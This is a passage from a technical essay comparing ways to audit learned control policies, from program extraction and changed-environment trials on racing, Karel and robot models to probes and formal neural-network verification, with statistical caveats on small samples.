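|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

The cautious networks drove more slowly than the original ones, but they were faster than the program on Aalborg and the two tracks below it in the table. A network can therefore handle these unseen tracks without being slower than a program.

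The samples are small. Four successes in four attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 47%. The three NDPS programs also all succeeded, which is compatible with a rate as low as 37%. The experiment does not show whether the program form helps. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if the search found faster NDPS programs, they too would crash on new tracks, but they did not test this.

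### Fewer inputs in Karel

In the original Karel comparison, the programs could check only a few facts about nearby cells, such as whether the way ahead was clear, while one of the networks received the entire grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same nearby facts as the programs, plus its last action. The network needed its last action because an agent on a staircase can observe the same surroundings going up and coming down.

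All the policies learned on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells. The table shows their average returns on grids of 100 by 100, where 1 is the maximum:

| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS programs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network with a memory | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
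| Network, nearby facts and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With the right inputs, the simple network matched the programs on two tasks and did much better on two others. On Harvester, every method failed on the large grid. On the small grid, the simple network scored 0.59 and the network given all the inputs scored 0.90, so restricting the inputs may also have lowered performance on this task.

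In the corridor example, the choice of inputs can matter more than whether the policy is a network or a program. Suppose the learner's only input is the coin's position minus the walker's. In the demonstrations, the walker moves right as this number falls from 9 to 0, then stops. If the coin is at cell 4 and the walker starts at cell 0, the number falls from 4 to 0. These values all appear in the demonstrations, so any network or program that fits the demonstrations will stop on the coin. Program B is impossible with this input because it depends on the walker's position. If the walker's position is the only input, B is the only rule left, as it was when the grammar lacked `coin`.

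The outcome therefore depends on which input the designers choose, and they need to know that the coin matters to choose correctly. Even then, the demonstrations do not determine what happens when the coin is behind the walker, because the number is never negative in them.

### Parking and a sparse maze

In the parking task, the space between the two parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. Each policy faced 100 starting positions in both settings:

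| Policy | Success in training | Success in test | Policies that solved all test starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machines | 26% | 16% | 2 of 30 |
| Networks | 86% | 18% | 0 of 15 |

Neither the state machines nor the networks were reliable. The networks lost far more of their ability in the tighter spaces, but they still succeeded slightly more often there than the state machines did. The last column gives little reason to prefer state machines, because even if one in 15 networks could solve every test start, a sample of 15 would have about a 36% chance of containing none.

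Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed a task that should favor programs, navigating a large maze with few walls. An agent that sees only adjacent cells cannot rely on following a wall there, so it has to remember where it has been. They used a language model to write and improve Python programs for a maze of 20 by 20 cells. After 21 rounds, the model had written breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that checks cells in order of their distance from the start. This program solved all ten test starts on both the small maze and a maze of 100 by 100 cells. Networks with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11 on average.

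The program's result comes from a single run, while the networks' averages cover 30. Breadth-first search also assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. Suppose two dead-end corridors, each ten cells long, start at the agent's cell. The algorithm checks the first cell of each corridor, then the second cell of each, and so on. An agent that can jump checks all 20 cells in 20 moves, but one that has to walk needs one step to reach the first cell, two to reach the next, and so on up to 20 for the last, for a total of 210. It could explore both corridors in 30 steps by going to the end of one, coming back and walking down the other.

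The language model probably also knew breadth-first search from its training data, whereas the networks had to learn everything from the maze. The experiment therefore shows that a program can express a rule that works at any size, but not how much of the success is due to the program form.

### From rewards to demonstrations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from policies trained on reward, and only some of it applies to policies trained by imitation. The advice to provide fewer inputs still applies, because an extra input such as a brake light can also mislead a policy trained by imitation.

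Adding the last action to the input, the second half of the Karel remedy, helped the Karel network but can backfire in imitation. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of input caused causal confusion. An imitator can achieve a low training error by repeating the demonstrator's last action. An agent that learns from reward experiences the consequences of its actions during training, so it gains nothing by repeating one that gets it stuck.

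The racing remedy of adjusting the reward has no direct equivalent for a cloned policy, which has no reward. Engineers could ask the demonstrators to drive more cautiously, but the demonstrations would then contain even fewer recoveries from mistakes.

The InterPReT racing study offers more direct evidence about imitation, because its programs did better than networks whose inputs came from the same users' instructions. The programs' structure therefore seems to have helped beyond the choice of inputs, although that structure contained people's knowledge of driving. ROTE's programs also predicted agents' actions on new maps better than behavior cloning did. However, some transformers learned rules that worked on inputs three times as long as their training examples, so a network can learn a general rule without anyone writing it as a program.

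### What demonstration-trained robots can do

The best argument for leaving learned behavior in opaque networks is that they have worked well on robots. Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and they learn mainly from demonstrations. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes one that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot recordings. On RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated household tasks, it succeeded 57.4% of the time, 10.8 percentage points more than the previous best method. The improvement was largest for combinations of tasks missing from its training data. On another benchmark, it beat the strongest alternative by 15.2 points when the textures in the scene changed.

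Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single general model performed as well as task-specialized versions. The model also let a new robot fold laundry, although the company had no laundry-folding data for that robot. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a physical robot performed multi-step tasks under conditions that differed from its training data. It scored 82.5%, with partial credit for completed steps, compared with 47.5% for a version without the paper's additional pretraining.

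No program extracted from a network has nearly this range. These programs usually do one task and take a short list of named numbers as input. Programs written by language models can control robots in more varied settings, but they usually leave perception to neural networks. For example, *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes an earlier method called Code as Policies, whose programs process the output of perception systems and call the robot's control functions.

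The robots' success still depends heavily on having the right demonstrations. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports that GR00T N1.5, a demonstration-trained model from Nvidia, succeeded in 0.2% of attempts at 16 multi-step tasks missing from its original training data. After further training on demonstrations of those tasks, it succeeded in 42.1%. The paper's own agent, which has no learned robot policy and saw no demonstrations of the tasks, succeeded in 28.1%, two-thirds of the further-trained model's rate.

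### Testing the network in changed environments

An auditor can check such a network by changing one feature of its environment and watching what it does. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) gives an example with π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. When the instruction named an object, such as a computer mouse, the robot put it in the right place in 19 of 20 trials. The robot failed all 20 trials when the instruction described the object instead, for example as the thing that controls a cursor, and all 20 with instructions such as picking the biggest object.

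The robot had moved the mouse in all five trials that named it, so it could grasp the mouse but could not work out which object the reworded instruction meant. Testers could find this without extracting a program, but they had to think of rewording the instruction. Twenty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%, so they don't prove that the robot never succeeds.

Testing a policy in a changed environment is informative only if the policy works in the original one. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 had an average success rate of 24% on unfamiliar tasks. On familiar tasks, its success rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to 0% for fitting an object onto a square peg. If an auditor changed the peg task and the robot failed again, the auditor could infer nothing about the rule the policy had learned.

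*PhyDEX* (2026) shows how common this problem can be. Most policies had success rates near zero in its tests of how robots deal with objects' physical properties. Success rates rose as the researchers made the tests less varied, but even without random variation, no policy exceeded 44% on any type of object. An auditor can investigate such failures by giving the policy information it may be unable to infer from images, such as an object's true physical properties. If the success rate then rises, missing information was part of the problem.

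Physical tests are also slow. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) compared seven models in more than 800 trials of 90 seconds each, which amounts to more than 20 hours of testing. Each model attempted each variant of a task only once. One model, ACT, succeeded in 18% of trials under familiar conditions and 8% under unfamiliar ones. With five variants per task, that is about 9 of 50 trials and 3 of 40, which are too few trials to be confident that the change in conditions made a difference.

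Showing that failures are rare takes much longer. If a robot succeeds in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and at 90 seconds each the trials take 7.5 hours. To lower that limit to 0.01%, testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure, or about a month of continuous operation.

### Looking inside with probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact from a network's internal signals. In the corridor, an auditor could record these signals in many states and train a probe to predict the coin's position. If the probe succeeds, the signals contain that information.

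A network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. For example, a network that has learned Program B may carry the coin's position through several layers but not use it to choose an action. To find out whether the information matters, the auditor has to change the relevant signal and see whether the action changes. Gerigk and colleagues went beyond success rates in this way, tracing the influence of irrelevant visual cues to the early layers of robot models.

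A probe can also fail because the auditor looks for the wrong quantity. The small network that implements Program A has two hidden units, one for how far the coin is to the right of the walker and one for how far it is to the left. These units contain the distance to the coin but not its position. Across all 100 states, a probe for the distance would be right every time, while the best possible probe for the position would be right only 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An auditor who probed only for the position might conclude that the network barely represents the coin, although the coin determines everything the network does.

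Probes take much less effort than physical trials because the auditor can reuse recorded images and doesn't have to translate the whole policy. But the auditor has to specify each quantity in advance, and a network may use one that nobody has a name for.

### Proving things about the network directly

Formal verification can cover whole regions of states at once. Suppose the walker is in cells 0 to 3 and the coin is in cells 5 to 9. The coin is then 2 to 9 cells to the right, so the two-unit network's score for "right" is at least 2. Its score for "left" is 0, and its score for "stop" is always 0.5. The verifier can therefore show that the network moves right in all 20 states without running each one.

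Such bounds can be too loose. Over the whole corridor, each unit can output anything from 0 to 9, so the bounds alone cannot rule out both being positive at once. The verifier then splits the problem by the coin's position. The unit for "left" is 0 when the coin is to the right or in the same cell, and the unit for "right" is 0 when the coin is to the left, so the two units are never positive together.

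Each unit in a neural network that needs a split can double the number of cases to check. With 300 such units, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, although good bounds eliminate most. A decision tree has only one case per leaf, so the 769-node tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for Pong has 385 cases.

In 2018, researchers compared a decision tree with a neural network by calculating how far the measurements in a state can change before the policy might choose a different action. For the tree, this took less than 2.9 seconds for each of five states. For the network, the verifier Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Reluplex also located the limit only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The researchers had trained the network separately, so the tree and the network did not represent the same policy.

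Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration command of one NDPS program changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next when recent readings of engine speed are almost constant. They considered their neural network, with three layers of 600 units, too large for the verification tools of the time.

Network verification has improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The table shows its results on some of them:

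| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The collision-avoidance problems originally took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem, and many take only a few seconds. The drone problems concern stability, which Bastani and colleagues knew how to verify for networks only by enumeration. The stability proofs use a small neural network to approximate the drone's motion, so they are only as reliable as that approximation.

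Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The competition's winning tool proved every VGG16 property but settled less than two-thirds of the problems for transformers about 1,800 times smaller. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 combines a language model with 4 billion parameters and an action component with 860 million. The whole model is about 35 times as large as VGG16, and its language model is a transformer. The competition offers no evidence that anyone could verify a useful property of the whole model.

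Verifiers can also be wrong. The organizers penalize tools for incorrect answers and for missing counterexamples, and one early-stage tool received 955 such penalties. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there could go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on other problems. Ladner and colleagues would like future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof checkers do for ordinary software. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

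One set of problems, involving a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, connects this work to programs. To make the problem manageable, the researchers attached a second network that generates the images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and angle and two for variations in the surroundings. They had also approximated the whole system with simple linear formulas, each covering its own region. The verifiers had to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula's output throughout the region.

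Eight tools settled all 60 of these problems, proving 59 and finding one counterexample. The proofs establish fidelity, which a ninth tool could not do because it relied on random sampling, though it gave the same answers. An auditor could use the same approach to prove that a readable program describes a network accurately throughout a region. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate. If that network always makes the end wall red, the proof does not show what happens when the wall is white.

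### What each audit finds, misses and costs

The table compares reading an extracted program with checking the network directly:

| Method | Can find | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a program | Inputs and rules nobody thought to test | Behavior the program fails to copy; faults in perception | Many queries, then a reader's time |
| Changed environments | Failures of the complete system, cameras included | Any change nobody tries | Hours of trials, especially on robots |
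| Probes and interventions | Where information is and whether it affects actions | Quantities nobody thinks to name | Access to the network's internals |
| Direct verification | A violation anywhere in a stated region | Anything outside the specification or the region | Computing time, which can exceed any practical limit |

The direct methods avoid two weaknesses of a program audit, because they involve no translation that could be inaccurate and no program that someone could misread. A physical test also includes the cameras and detectors, so it can catch a walker that heads for a red wall instead of the coin.

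The direct methods, however, require the tester to suspect a fault first. A tester can discover Program B in a single trial by moving the coin, but can run thousands of trials without seeing the fault if they never think to move it. The Pong researchers, for example, hid the opponent only after they read a tree that followed the opponent's paddle.

When a robot model is too large to translate into a program, auditors must use other sources, such as the demonstrations, to decide which faults to test for. An auditor can list the features that always occur together in the demonstrations, for example an instruction and a camera angle, and test the model with each pair separated in turn. Testing ten pairs this way takes five hours at 20 trials per pair and 90 seconds per trial. Testing every combination of the ten would take 512 hours, so an auditor will usually have to choose which combinations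 to test, and may miss a fault that appears only when two pairs are separated at the same time.
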